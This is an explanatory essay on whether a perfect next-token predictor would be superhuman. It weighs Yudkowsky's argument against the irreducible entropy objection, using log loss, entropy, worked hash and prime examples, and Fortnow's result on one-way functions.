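# Is the Perfect Text Predictor Superhuman, or Is the Rest Just Noise? The Irreducible Entropy Objection

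## How text predictors are scored, and the claim that a perfect one would be superhuman

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues by training on an enormous body of text, nearly all of it written by people. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a perfect predictor would be superhuman, because predicting exactly what someone will write is harder than being the person who writes it. He was rejecting the view, held by many people, that a system trained to imitate human writing can at best become as capable as a human.

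Proponents of the irreducible entropy objection answer that argument by pointing out that much of what comes next in a text is noise. A predictor gets the best achievable score on noise by outputting the correct probabilities, and outputting the correct probability of a coin flip doesn't take exceptional intelligence. Judging between the two sides requires knowing how predictors are scored.

### Log loss and entropy

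A language model processes text as tokens, chunks that range from a single character or digit to a whole word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It is then scored by a penalty called log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. With logarithms in base 2, the penalty is measured in bits. It is 1 bit if the model gave that token a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and about 10 bits for 1/1000. The penalty is zero at a probability of 1 and rises to infinity as the probability falls to 0. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average penalty.

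Now suppose a source emits heads 70% of the time and tails 30%, each flip independent of the others. A predictor that puts 50% on heads pays exactly 1 bit per flip, whatever happens. A predictor that puts 70% on heads pays 0.515 bits when heads comes and 1.737 bits when tails comes, which averages out to

0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.881 bits.

Putting more than the true probability on heads makes the average score worse, even though heads is the favourite. A predictor that puts 90% on heads averages 1.10 bits, which is worse than the 50% predictor's 1 bit, and one that puts 99% on heads averages about 2.0. The 0.881 bits is the entropy of the source, and no predictor given only the odds can average less. The 50% predictor averages 0.119 bits more than that. This surplus is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution and the predictor's, a measure of how far apart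 the two are.

The split holds in general. Write p for the true probabilities and q for the predictor's. The average loss, also called the cross-entropy, is −Σ p log q, and adding and subtracting Σ p log p gives

−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

cross-entropy = entropy + KL divergence.

The entropy term does not contain q, so improving the predictor cannot change it. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when q equals p for every outcome.

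For text, p is the true conditional distribution of the next token given the preceding text, under the process that produces the text. Averaged over all contexts, the entropy term becomes the conditional entropy and the KL term becomes the predictor's excess loss. A predictor with zero excess loss is loss-optimal. The identity does not account for how long a distribution takes to work out, whether a microsecond or a trillion years, and much of the dispute stems from this omission.

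Published losses come in two main units, nats per token and bits per byte. Researchers who train models usually take natural logarithms and report nats per token, where one nat is about 1.443 bits. These figures are hard to compare across models because different models cut text into different tokens. If two models assign the same total probability to a document, but one uses tokens of 4 bytes on average and the other tokens of 3 bytes, the first might score 2.0 nats per token and the second 1.5, though neither is the better predictor. Dividing the total loss in bits by the number of bytes in the document removes the difference, and both models score 0.72 bits per byte.

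### Two meanings of "perfect"

A perfect predictor could mean one that names the next token every time, with a log loss of zero, or one that outputs the next token's true probability, with a log loss equal to the conditional entropy. For the 70% source, the first standard is far harder to meet because it requires foreknowledge of every flip, whereas the second requires only the 70% figure. A commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* similarly distinguished simulating a coin flip from predicting one, and argued that a satisfactory simulation of a fair coin only has to come up heads half the time, which is much easier than calling the outcome of an actual flip.

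Log loss rewards a predictor for giving each possible next token its true probability. A predictor that always named the next token correctly and with certainty would score better, but if the source has any randomness, no predictor with the same information can do this. The two predictors give the same output only when the preceding text already determines the next token. The true probability of that token is then 1, so a predictor that outputs true probabilities also names the token.

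### The view Yudkowsky was attacking

Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, published his argument on 8 April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He uses "GPTs" to mean language models of that type in general. He set out to refute the common opinion that such models can't surpass human intelligence. A commenter under the post recalled skilled Google engineers saying that even huge networks must cap out at human-level intelligence because the internet is human-level. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a milder version to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggesting that next-token prediction might help machines match human performance but never surpass it.

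The debate has continued even though newer models have replaced the ones that started it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* opens with readers who accept that developers also fine-tune models and train them with reinforcement learning, but say these are extra layers on a machine that basically runs on next-token prediction. Yudkowsky's argument concerns only the next-token prediction stage.

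He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and assigning probabilities to the next word of every text on the internet. He then asks whether this job could demand more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of that text had, and uses a series of cases to argue that it does.

### Primes and hashes

Somewhere on the internet, Yudkowsky supposes, there is a list of triples, each made up of a product of two primes followed by the first prime and then the second. A line of it might read 8051, 83, 97. Whoever wrote that line picked 83 and 97 and multiplied them, which takes a minute with a pencil. A predictor meets the line from the left. It has 8051 in front of it and has to come up with 83, so it has to factor. With four digits this is a nuisance. With several hundred, nobody knows a feasible way to do it on an ordinary computer, and Yudkowsky says outright that GPT will not manage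 it for primes of any significant size. (Once the first prime is there, the second is a matter of division, so the whole difficulty falls on the first.)

Log loss fully reflects this difficulty. Suppose each prime has 300 digits. A predictor that cannot factor does little better than guessing uniformly among the 300-digit primes, and it loses close to 1,000 bits on the first of the pair. A predictor that can factor loses at most 1 bit, because it doesn't know which prime the writer put first. Nearly all of the first predictor's loss is therefore excess loss.

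Tom Shlomi, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, gave a general reason why such cases exist. A predictor that saw the steps of a process in causal order would never end up doing better than the process itself, but writers often state an outcome before the details that led to it. Shlomi observed that a good enough predictor trained on texts that print the outputs of circuits before the inputs would be an NP-oracle, a device that solves in one step any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Shlomi did not expect a real model to become one, because training and architecture are limited, but nothing in the loss function rules it out.

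Yudkowsky's companion example is a list of hashes, each followed by its plaintext. A hash function quickly turns any text into a short scrambled string, and nobody knows an efficient way to reverse a good one. A writer can easily produce a pair by choosing a phrase, hashing it, and printing the hash first. Predicting the phrase from the hash requires breaking the function, at least when the phrase is too unusual to find by trying likely candidates.

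He uses the pair to contrast two ways of training a network. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network produces samples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. A network generating hash pairs can choose a phrase first and then hash it, and the result will pass even if the second network can compute hashes. A predictor can't do this, because it is scored on the particular phrase in the document. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who agreed with much of the post, thought the comparison was poorly chosen. He said that a GAN that has to continue a given text in a human-looking way has an even harder task than a next-token predictor. That seems right, because a GAN shown the hash would also have to find a phrase that fits, and it could not spread probability over several phrases.

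### News, results and the shadow of the world

Lists of primes make up a tiny share of what people write, so Yudkowsky also needs more ordinary cases. He points to the results sections of scientific papers and to news stories. A reporter writes down what happened that day, but a predictor given only the first half of the story has to predict what happened, and no human may be clever enough to do that.

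*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a worked example. A model is predicting the next word of a hospital report, which says that a patient became confused and developed tremors on the third day, and that serum ammonia levels were found to be. The model puts 70% on "elevated", 20% on "normal" and the remaining 10% on other words. The next word is "normal", so the model's loss is 2.3 bits, compared with 0.5 if the word had been "elevated". Training then shifts every parameter very slightly in the direction that would have made "normal" more likely. The doctor who wrote the report only had to read off a measurement, while the model had to predict it from the symptoms. After enough rounds of this, the argument goes, the model makes certain diagnoses better than most doctors do. The page supports that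 last step by referring to benchmarks that compare models with doctors, but gives no figures from them.

These cases rest on a remark Yudkowsky credits to Sutskever, that text is the shadow of the causal processes that produced it, so a system can learn to predict the text only by learning to predict those processes. Yudkowsky does not say where Sutskever made the remark, but Sutskever was saying very similar things in public at the time. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) reports a conversation with the head of NVIDIA, the day after GPT-4 came out, in which Sutskever said that a network trained to predict the next word learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". In the transcript in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he explains more fully that compressing statistical correlations really well requires a model of whatever produced them, even though training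 may look like learning only the correlations.

In the interview with Patel, Sutskever also concluded that a good enough network, asked what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, might extrapolate from ordinary people to a person who has never existed. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". This argument differs from Yudkowsky's and is more speculative. Log loss measures how well a model predicts text that people have written, so a low loss does not establish how well the model would generalise to an imaginary genius.

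### Errors, slow writing and "mongo"

Yudkowsky thinks a system trained to predict human writing need not be as error-prone as the writers, because predicting a mistake can take more skill than making it. A schoolboy who forgets to carry when he adds makes his mistakes without trying, but a predictor has to know the correct sum, know his habit, and work out how the habit changes the answer. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays you so well that she reproduces your errors at the right moments, which doesn't mean she is as prone to them as you are. The argument is convincing for habitual mistakes but much less so for random ones. Jan Kulveit, the post's most persistent critic, likened predicting random mistakes to predicting lottery numbers.

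Some text also takes a long time to produce. A person may spend an hour on the verses of a rap battle or several days on an essay. The model has to assign probabilities for each token after a fixed number of computing steps, which Yudkowsky guesses is 200 for GPT-4, "or however many layers it's got". Other commenters pointed out that some people can rap well on the spot. That is true, but it doesn't much affect the argument, because plenty of other text gives the result of a long computation without the intermediate steps. One line of a table in an engineering report may have taken a week to calculate, and the training loss includes the model's prediction error on every digit.

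In the last case, somebody asks you to make up random words, and you say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." Yudkowsky imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps also reads your entire social media history, and then gives a 20% probability to "mongo" as the fourth. He adds that GPTs are not at this level. The mind's loss on "mongo" would be 2.3 bits, compared with 23.5 bits for a predictor that knew only that five letters were coming, all equally likely. Such a mind could impersonate you very well, but that would not mean it was only as clever as you are. To predict a word that you only had to make up, it would have to work out who was talking in enough detail to anticipate a whim.

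Yudkowsky also holds that deciding whom to be is the harder part of prediction, not a small addition to a general ability to be anyone. He gives the example of chipping a flint handaxe. Someone who can predict how the stone will break does not do it by having a talent for being stone and then choosing which stone to be.

### How much the argument claims

Yudkowsky concludes *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* by saying that the task developers train GPTs to do is harder than being a human, which he calls a naked mathematical truth. In the comments, he explained that he was making a narrower claim, that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task". He was rejecting the inference that a network that learns to imitate human text has no use for abilities humans lack, and so will never acquire them. He agreed that it would be false to say that the tasks used to train AI systems are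 harder in principle than the tasks humans evolved to solve, even if both were solved perfectly.

None of this implies that any given model will come near the optimum. One commenter objected that near-perfect prediction is not worth discussing, because no network of realistic size with a realistic amount of data will achieve it. Another replied that Yudkowsky had not claimed one would. The later *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* says "we don't know" whether language models in particular will learn enough to automate science. It argues only that training on human text sets no fundamental limit.

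The same page cites the game of Go as evidence. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games and from playing against itself, and beat the world's best players. A year and a half later, AlphaGo Zero used no human games and passed the top players within three days. This is good evidence that learning can continue past the human level. It is weaker evidence about prediction, because both programs were rewarded for winning, while a pure predictor of human moves is rewarded only for guessing the move the human made, good or bad.

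The narrow version of the claim is true if there is any text on which a human-level predictor would still have excess loss to remove, and a single list of factored numbers is enough for that. But removing that loss need not make a model more useful, because log loss gives every token the same weight. A commenter called Ward A illustrated this with a sentence that begins "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". Readers care whether the model knows the country, but the loss also penalizes it for failing to predict "rainy". Ward A believed that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, already predicted most text better than people can. If so, GPT-2 beat humans at prediction without becoming superhuman at anything people wanted. The more interesting claim is that some of the excess loss can be removed only by abilities that would impress us. How much of it depends on which of Yudkowsky's examples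 ordinary text resembles.

### Which continuations the context settles

In some of the examples, the preceding text completely or almost completely determines what comes next, though working it out may be hard. In the others, several continuations are possible, and the predictor that minimizes loss spreads its probability among them.

| Example | Does the context fix what follows? | What a loss-optimal predictor outputs |
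|---|---|---|
| Product, then its two primes | Yes, apart from the order of the primes | Nearly all its probability on the correct digits |
| Hash, then plaintext | Yes, if only one plausible text has that hash | Nearly all its probability on that text |
| News and experimental results | Seldom | A share for each outcome, matching how often it follows such a context |
| Human errors | Habitual slips largely, random ones no | High probability on a known habit, a little on each of many accidents |
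| Text crafted over hours | The results of calculations yes, the choice of words mostly no | Near-certainty on some tokens and a wide spread on others |
| The invented word "mongo" | No | A thin spread over a great many invented words |

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for the primes and the hashes, where the two meanings of "perfect" coincide. The right answer has a true probability close to 1, so a loss-optimal predictor must find it.

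The hospital report is different. Suppose that among reports that begin in exactly this way, "elevated" comes next 70% of the time and "normal" 20%. Then the model in the example was already predicting as well as anything could with the same information, and its loss of 2.3 bits was bad luck. Training on this one report would push it towards "normal", training on the others would push it back, and on average the pushes would cancel. Getting to 70% may have required a lot of medical knowledge, but the context contains nothing more that would improve the prediction.

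Whether predicting "mongo" well takes superhuman ability depends on how much the context reveals. If three nonsense words and a lifetime of posts narrow the fourth down to a handful of candidates, a loss-optimal predictor has to find them, which would be astonishing. If they don't, the predictor spreads its probability over thousands of possible nonsense words, and a person with a good sense of how such words sound might do nearly as well.

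## The objection: much of what comes next is noise

If the best possible prediction for "mongo" is a thin spread over thousands of nonsense words, a predictor can be perfect on that word without reading anyone's mind. The irreducible entropy objection holds that a good deal of human writing is like this. It has four steps:

1. Log loss is lowest, on average, for a predictor that outputs the true conditional distribution.
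2. Given the preceding text, much of what people write next is free choice or accident.
3. On that part of the text, the best possible output is a spread of probabilities, not a correct guess.
4. So the best possible loss does not require inverting the process that made the text.

Inverting the process means inferring from the text so far the particular thought, measurement or calculation that produced the next word. A predictor must do this to recover a phrase from its hash, for example.

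The objection has no standard statement. Its parts appear, mostly separately, in comment threads, a blog essay and technical papers written for other purposes.

Step 1 is textbook information theory. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, illustrate it with an "omniscient" algorithm, which has a complete description of the data source and everything the source has produced so far. Its log loss is still nonzero and equals the conditional entropy, because it has only the probabilities of what comes next. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* splits the loss in the same way for a machine that imitates one person, and describes the part that no machine can remove as "how random the human is".

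The blog essay *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) comes closest to stating the objection in full. It argues that training on internet text only brings a model closer to the true probabilities of such text. Many hypotheses about the people behind the text will fit the same words, especially when the text has many authors and plenty of errors. Perfect Bayesian inference would give each hypothesis its correct weight, but the weights could still be widely spread. Observation alone often leaves this uncertainty, which is why scientists run experiments, but a model learning from a fixed body of text can't run any. The essay mainly argues against a different claim, that more training on web text leads to superintelligence, so it doesn't set out the four steps.

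The objection assumes that a model trained to predict is only matching a distribution, and that assumption is disputed. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) lists "likelihood modeling is merely distribution matching" among its paradoxes of information.

### Lottery numbers and coin flips

The best-known argument for steps 2 and 3 comes from Kulveit's reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He wrote that a predictor can often predict a person's systematic errors by emulating whatever process led to them, but that predicting the random ones is like predicting lottery numbers.

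A lottery that draws 6 balls from 49 has 13,983,816 possible results. The best predictor gives each the same probability and has a loss of 23.7 bits on every draw. Anyone who can count the combinations can match it. Doing better would take information about the balls and the machine that newspaper articles about past draws don't contain, no matter how many there are.

Typing errors work the same way. Suppose someone hits a wrong key once in every 500 letters, at random. A predictor that assigns a 1 in 500 chance to a slip at every letter loses about 10 bits per 500 letters to the slips, plus a little more because which wrong key he hits is also uncertain. No predictor can reduce this loss without a view of the typist's fingers. Predicting the typist as well as possible requires estimating how often he slips, which a human proofreader could do.

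Kulveit also used the lottery to argue that what a loss function rewards in principle reveals little about what a system will learn. Human drives lead some people to try to predict winning numbers, but their attempts reveal very little about them because the task is impossible. He did not go on to step 4. He agreed with Yudkowsky that nothing in next-token prediction caps a system at human level, and he called the task's difficulty unlimited in the limit. He was mainly interested in how limited systems allocate their resources.

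The coin-flip contrast has a similar history. The commenter who said that simulating a coin is easier than predicting one was answering someone who saw no real difference between simulators and predictors, not attacking Yudkowsky. But the contrast still supports the objection, because under log loss the best predictor of a coin needs only what a simulator needs. It gets the best possible score by outputting 50% for heads, and sampling from that output simulates the coin satisfactorily. Another commenter in the same thread gave the example of white noise, which is unpredictable at each point even though its spectrum, the strength of each frequency in it, is very predictable.

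### How open the next word is

Step 2 is an empirical claim, and researchers have collected some evidence by asking many people to continue the same text. Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, used the Provo Corpus, in which an average of about 40 people supplied the next word for each of 2,687 contexts from 55 passages. To measure how much people differ, the researchers split the answers for each context into two groups and calculated the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if the groups gave the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they had no word in common. The average was 0.443.

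Some of that distance comes from the small size of the groups, but there would be none if everyone gave the same answer. If everyone chose at random between two equally likely words, two groups of 20 would differ by about 0.13 on average. A distance of 0.443 therefore suggests that in many contexts people choose from a much wider range of words.

These are readers' guesses, however, not forty continuations by the author. Their variety shows that the next word is uncertain for people who have read the passage so far. But some readers may have guessed badly, and a better predictor might be able to narrow the choice down from the same passage.

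Language models do not reproduce this human variety well. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, found a poor match for GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT. They suspected that training exposes models to too little of this variety, and Groot and colleagues tested the idea. Ordinary training shows a model only the one word that the author wrote. More of this training on the original passages barely changed GPT-2's distance from the human answers, which went from 0.607 to 0.612. Training it on all the human answers lowered the distance to 0.550. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is nearly sixty times as large and has additional training to follow instructions, the distance fell from 0.812 to 0.499. Both models are small by current standards, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that models have to learn the right spread and may learn it badly.

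There is also a less statistical reason to accept step 2. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, considered how many acceptable Russian translations a given foreign text has. The mathematician observed that it is only this leftover freedom that allows anyone to translate poetry as poetry, because metre and rhyme use up a good part of it. So a predictor that knew exactly what a writer meant to say would still face many ways of saying it. (Kolmogorov was counting the available options here. A translator with strong habits might choose among them quite predictably.)

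*Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, a forum post, defines noise as the gap between the likelihood of the most likely next word and that of the word the writer chose. One commenter replied that the gap might sometimes be noise and sometimes creativity, and another comment answered that signal and noise depend on one's perspective. The post's definition doesn't work for the objection because it makes a fair coin noiseless. Both sides are equally likely, so the gap is always zero. The objection needs conditional entropy, which treats a typo and a fine metaphor the same if the context makes them equally improbable.

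### The price of "mongo"

Yudkowsky's imagined mind gives "mongo" a probability of 20%, and so loses 2.3 bits when the word comes. Now suppose that the first three nonsense words, together with everything else the mind has read, leave a million words equally likely. The best predictor gives each of them one chance in a million and loses

log₂(1,000,000) = 19.9 bits,

whichever word comes. No mind with the same information can average less. One that put 20% on an arbitrary favourite, and shared the other 80% among the remaining words, would lose 2.3 bits one time in a million and 20.3 bits the rest of the time.

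A 20% probability for "mongo" is right only if the mind has information that makes the word 200,000 times likelier than it would be among a million equally likely options. Yudkowsky assumes the mind can get this information from your entire social media history, but people's posts may not contain it. A more intelligent reader can extract more from the posts, but only information that is already there.

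On the Effective Altruism Forum, Connor Blake raised this doubt about the example. Yudkowsky describes text as the shadow of a writer's thoughts, and Blake asked how anyone knows that the shadow holds enough to reconstruct them. He compared text to a CT scan, which can show a tumour but lacks the resolution to show which gene mutated. The comparison is a good one for "mongo". Blake also doubted that a model trained on human text could make new discoveries in mathematics or physics, but that doesn't follow from the comparison, because a discovery need not depend on recovering anyone's private thoughts.

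Even the mind in the story would face mostly noise. Suppose its reading of the speaker justifies giving "mongo" a 20% probability and treating the other 999,999 words as equally likely. Then it loses 2.3 bits one time in five and 20.3 bits the other four times, an average of 16.7. Its insight into the speaker lowers the average loss by only 3.3 bits from the 19.9 it would have if it treated all million words as equally likely. Good second and third guesses would lower the loss further, but the mind would need more information to make them.

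### Noise depends on what the predictor knows

In these calculations the word "mongo" stays the same while the amount of noise changes, because entropy is always relative to some body of information. In symbols,

H(next word | page, author's other writings) ≤ H(next word | page).

On average, further information lowers the entropy or leaves it unchanged. If the author's old posts showed that he drew all his nonsense words from his own list of a thousand, using each equally often, the unavoidable loss would drop from 19.9 bits to 10.

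Kolmogorov described experiments in which the probability department at Moscow State University had people guess how literary texts would continue. He noted that the results depended on what a guesser already knew about the language, the style and the content. One guesser, N. G. Rychkov, did so well that less successful guessers suggested telepathic contact with the authors.

A language model brings a lot of prior knowledge too. The page may be three sentences long, but the model may have trained on thousands of pages by the same writer, and it may recognise the writer from the style. The right floor for such a model is therefore the entropy given the page and everything it learned in training. This is lower than the entropy for a stranger who sees only the page, and much harder to estimate. In an extreme case, the training data included the page itself. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post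 pointed out that a model could memorise random sequences that appeared more than once in its training data. Their entropy would then be close to zero for that model, though it would have learned nothing that helps it predict a new one.

Another commenter tried a gentler version of the "mongo" test on the ChatGPT of the time. He described himself as an American technology executive in his late thirties, an amateur historian who had read a lot of classical philosophy, and asked for five guesses at his favourite novel. All five were wrong, and so were the next five, led by *Dune*, after he revealed that the book was science fiction. It was Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. This was a single informal trial, as he said himself. Each fact about him ruled out some novels, but many still fitted the description, so even a perfect predictor given only that description would have had to spread its probability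 among them.

Commenters under *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* debated how far the narrowing can go. Someone had proposed training a model on scientific papers up to 2010 and asking it to produce those of 2020. A critic answered that papers report facts that earlier papers don't determine, such as the properties of a newly found species of bacteria. Another participant cited Darwin, who saw an oddly shaped orchid and correctly deduced that a moth with a very long proboscis must exist. The critic granted that some facts can be pieced together but insisted that the world holds a lot of randomness. The reply was that deducing some facts is enough, because getting them right still lowers the model's loss.

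Both of them had a point. The orchid was evidence about the moth, and most people who saw it didn't draw the inference, so a cleverer observer could predict more from the same evidence. But if nothing in the record bears on a bacterium, a cleverer observer can't predict any more about it than anyone else. Ordinary readers fail to predict what comes next in both cases, so an objector can't show that a continuation is noise just by pointing out that people can't predict it.

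### The true distribution of a text written once

Step 1 also assumes that there is a true distribution for the predictor to output. It is less clear what that means for text than for a coin, because a coin can be tossed again and most texts were written only once.

Kolmogorov saw little difficulty in applying entropy to a flow of congratulatory telegrams, because there are many of them, they have little to do with each other, and frequencies can be used in place of probabilities. But he asked what it really meant to ask how much information *War and Peace* contains, and whether it was reasonable to include the novel in a set of "possible novels" or to assume a probability distribution over that set.

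*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* points out that a source with only two possible messages conveys at most 1 bit on average, however complex the messages are. If *War and Peace* and *Anna Karenina* were the only two possible novels, a predictor would need at most 1 bit on average to encode whichever one it was given. The first few words would identify the novel and so determine the rest.

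A commenter under Yudkowsky's post had the same trouble with "the distribution of internet text". In the strictest sense, this person wrote, that distribution is the internet text itself, and everything GPT outputs is an error. By that definition there is almost no noise, because almost any passage of a few dozen words occurs only once (copies aside), and the exact frequencies give probability 1 to the word that followed it. The best predictor would then be one that had memorised the internet, and it would be useless on text it hadn't seen. Saying anything about new text requires a broader notion of where text comes from.

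We could treat probability as physical chance, a feature of the world like the chance that a radioactive atom decays within the hour. The phrase "how random the human is" suggests this reading. A writer would then have a certain real chance of producing each word, perhaps because of random events in the brain. Nobody knows how much this kind of randomness affects what people write. Physical chance also doesn't quite fit the objection, because the physical chance of "mongo" depends on the writer's whole state at that moment, including a decision made half a second earlier, whereas the predictor has only the page. Many different states of the writer are compatible with the same page, and a predictor has to weigh them. Physics could supply the weights only if we picked some earlier moment and asked how the world might have gone from there, and the weights would depend on which moment we picked.

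The Bayesian option treats probability as the degree of belief an ideal reasoner would have, given a starting point (the prior) and the available evidence. This works for a text written only once. "Mongo" may have had a definite cause in the speaker's brain, but it is noise for any reasoner whose evidence doesn't reveal that cause. The drawback is that there is no longer a single true distribution. Two ideal reasoners with different priors can read the same page and reach different distributions, and each will expect its own to have the lower loss. Sharing a very large body of training text should bring their distributions closer on common matters, but less so on one person's inventions.

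In Jeon and Van Roy's set-up, an unknown F stands for the source of the data and fixes the probability of each next token, while the learner starts with a prior over what F might be. The irreducible part of the loss is the entropy that remains once F is known. This definition is clear, but someone has to decide what F includes. If F covers only the general habits of English writers, a lot of entropy remains. Less remains if F covers the tastes of this particular writer, and none would remain if it included every whim the writer will ever have.

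In practice, researchers can often measure a model well enough by averaging its loss over passages drawn at random from a large pool of text it has not seen. This average is a definite number even though each author wrote only once, because the randomness comes from the draw. Researchers cannot tell from the average alone how much of the loss a better predictor could remove.

The Bayesian reading suits the objection best because it lets human choices have causes. Step 2 then requires only that the page and everything the predictor has learned leave much of the continuation uncertain. That is very plausible for invented words, typos and choices between synonyms, but much less obvious for the outcome of an experiment or an election, which a better reader of the evidence might predict more accurately.

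### What falls if step 2 is right

If much of human text is open in this sense, failing to name the next word doesn't show that a predictor has more to learn. Random errors and most choices of wording are then not evidence that low loss requires superhuman ability, and neither is "mongo", unless the speaker's history makes it predictable. Even a perfect predictor would not know what everyone was about to say.

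The objection doesn't affect the narrower claim that Yudkowsky defended in the comments. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* told Kulveit that the post was about the slope of the loss function at human level, never its minimum. The question was whether a predictor as able as a human could still lower its loss by becoming more able. Noise doesn't prevent this, because log loss adds up token by token. Suppose a page of prose about number theory adds 5,000 unavoidable bits to every predictor's loss and ends with a 600-digit number followed by its factors, on which a predictor that can't factor loses another 1,000. Learning to factor still lowers the loss by almost 1,000 bits, as it would if the prose had added nothing.

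That example also shows where the argument fails. Step 3 concerns only the open part of the text, but step 4 draws a conclusion about all of it. The conclusion is false when the continuation is determined. Reaching the best possible loss on a hash followed by its phrase requires inverting the process that made the text.

The coin-flip contrast fails for the same reason. Predicting a single coin flip as well as possible takes no more ability than simulating it, but a list of hashes and phrases is easy to simulate and may be infeasible to predict.

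A loss-optimal predictor therefore has to spread its probability over many continuations in some places, concentrate it on one in others, and distinguish the two cases. Groot and colleagues saw a small sign that this is hard to learn. The training that taught Mistral-7B-Instruct to match the variety of human answers also made it worse at questions with a single right answer.

A weaker version of step 4 is true. When the preceding text and the predictor's other knowledge don't determine the next word, the predictor can reach the best possible loss by assigning the right probabilities, without finding what caused that particular word. But the four steps assume that those probabilities are easy to work out.

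## The reply: the true probabilities can themselves be hard to compute

The true probabilities of a coin are easy to find because one number covers every flip. For text, they change with every context, and there is no guarantee that anyone can compute them in a reasonable time. A predictor that can't compute the right distribution has to output a different one, which raises its average loss above the irreducible entropy.

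The clearest cases are continuations determined by the preceding text, such as a phrase printed after its own hash. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces 256 bits, normally enough to leave only one plausible phrase, so the phrase has almost no conditional entropy. Even if a predictor only has to output the true distribution, here that requires identifying the phrase. Spreading probability thinly was right for "mongo", but here a predictor that divided its probability equally among a million phrases, including the right one, would lose 19.9 bits, while the loss-optimal predictor would lose almost nothing.

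### Generating pairs and predicting them

Writing such a pair is easy because the writer starts from the phrase. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, describes the gap between writer and predictor using two properties of probability distributions over strings. A distribution is sampleable if a fast program with access to random numbers can generate strings with the right frequencies. It is computable if a fast program can work out, for any string, the total probability of that string and every string before it in dictionary order. A program is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the string's length.

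Computability in this sense is equivalent to next-token prediction. All strings that begin with the same prefix are consecutive in dictionary order, so subtracting one cumulative probability from another gives the probability of the prefix. Dividing the probability of the prefix followed by a 1 by the probability of the prefix alone gives the probability that the next bit is 1. Fortnow also proves the converse. The next-bit probabilities can also be used to generate strings one bit at a time, so every computable distribution is sampleable.

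The converse fails if one-way functions exist. A one-way function f is quick to compute, but given f(x) for a randomly chosen x, any fast algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, "negligible" means that the chance shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the input's length. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

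Fortnow's example is the distribution of pairs (f(x), x), where x is a random string and f is one-way. A pair is easy to generate by drawing x, computing f(x), and printing f(x) first. Suppose that a fast predictor existed for these pairs, and assume for simplicity that f never gives two inputs the same output. Given f(x), the probability that the first bit of x is 1 must be either 0 or 1, because f(x) determines x. The predictor would therefore give us the first bit, and we could append it to f(x) and get the next bit the same way. Repeating this for every bit would quickly recover x from f(x), so f would not be one-way.

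The probability of a complete pair is also easy to compute. If x has n bits, the probability is 2⁻ⁿ when the first half equals f(x) and 0 otherwise, so computing f once is enough. The same program can therefore generate pairs and compute the exact probability of any complete pair, yet be unable to compute the probabilities of what comes next given only the first half.

A GAN can choose a phrase first and then print its hash, which is easier than finding a phrase that matches a given hash. A commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argued that training on log loss steers a model away from this method, so it generates a meaningless string of characters followed by an unrelated phrase.

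Another participant objected that any improvement in guessing the phrase in advance, say from a chance of 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰, would still help the model predict the hash. In principle it would, but a correct guess saves at most 256 bits on the hash, so a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of guessing correctly saves less than 0.00000003 bits per pair on average. The first commenter replied that training would favour a model that simply gave each possible hash character its base rate, which seems right.

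### One hash in both orders

A numerical example shows how much this inability matters. Suppose a writer picks a plaintext at random from 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely strings, which is about as unpredictable as eight words picked at random from a list of just under 6,000. The writer then computes its 256-bit hash. Two plaintexts could share a hash, but the chance that any two of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings do is only about 2⁻⁵⁷, so we can ignore it.

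If the document gives the plaintext first, a predictor can do no better than treat all 2¹⁰⁰ strings as equally likely, so it loses log₂(2¹⁰⁰) = 100 bits. Any competent predictor can then compute the hash and predict every bit of it with certainty, which keeps the total loss at 100 bits.

Only 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes belong to any of the plaintexts. If the hash comes first, a loss-optimal predictor gives each of those hashes a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the rest zero, so its loss on the hash is 100 bits. It treats roughly the first 100 bits as coin flips, since about half of the plaintexts still possible at each position have a 1 there in their hash. Those bits rule out nearly every plaintext, so the last 156 bits of the hash add little loss. The plaintext that follows adds none, so the total is again 100 bits.

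A predictor that cannot invert the hash gives each bit of it a probability of one half, for a loss of 256 bits. The hash then doesn't help it predict the plaintext that follows, so it loses another 100 bits there.

| Order in the document | Predictor | Loss on the hash | Loss on the plaintext | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext, then hash | Any that can compute the hash | 0 | 100 | 100 bits |
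| Hash, then plaintext | Loss-optimal | 100 | 0 | 100 bits |
| Hash, then plaintext | Unable to invert the hash | 256 | 100 | 356 bits |

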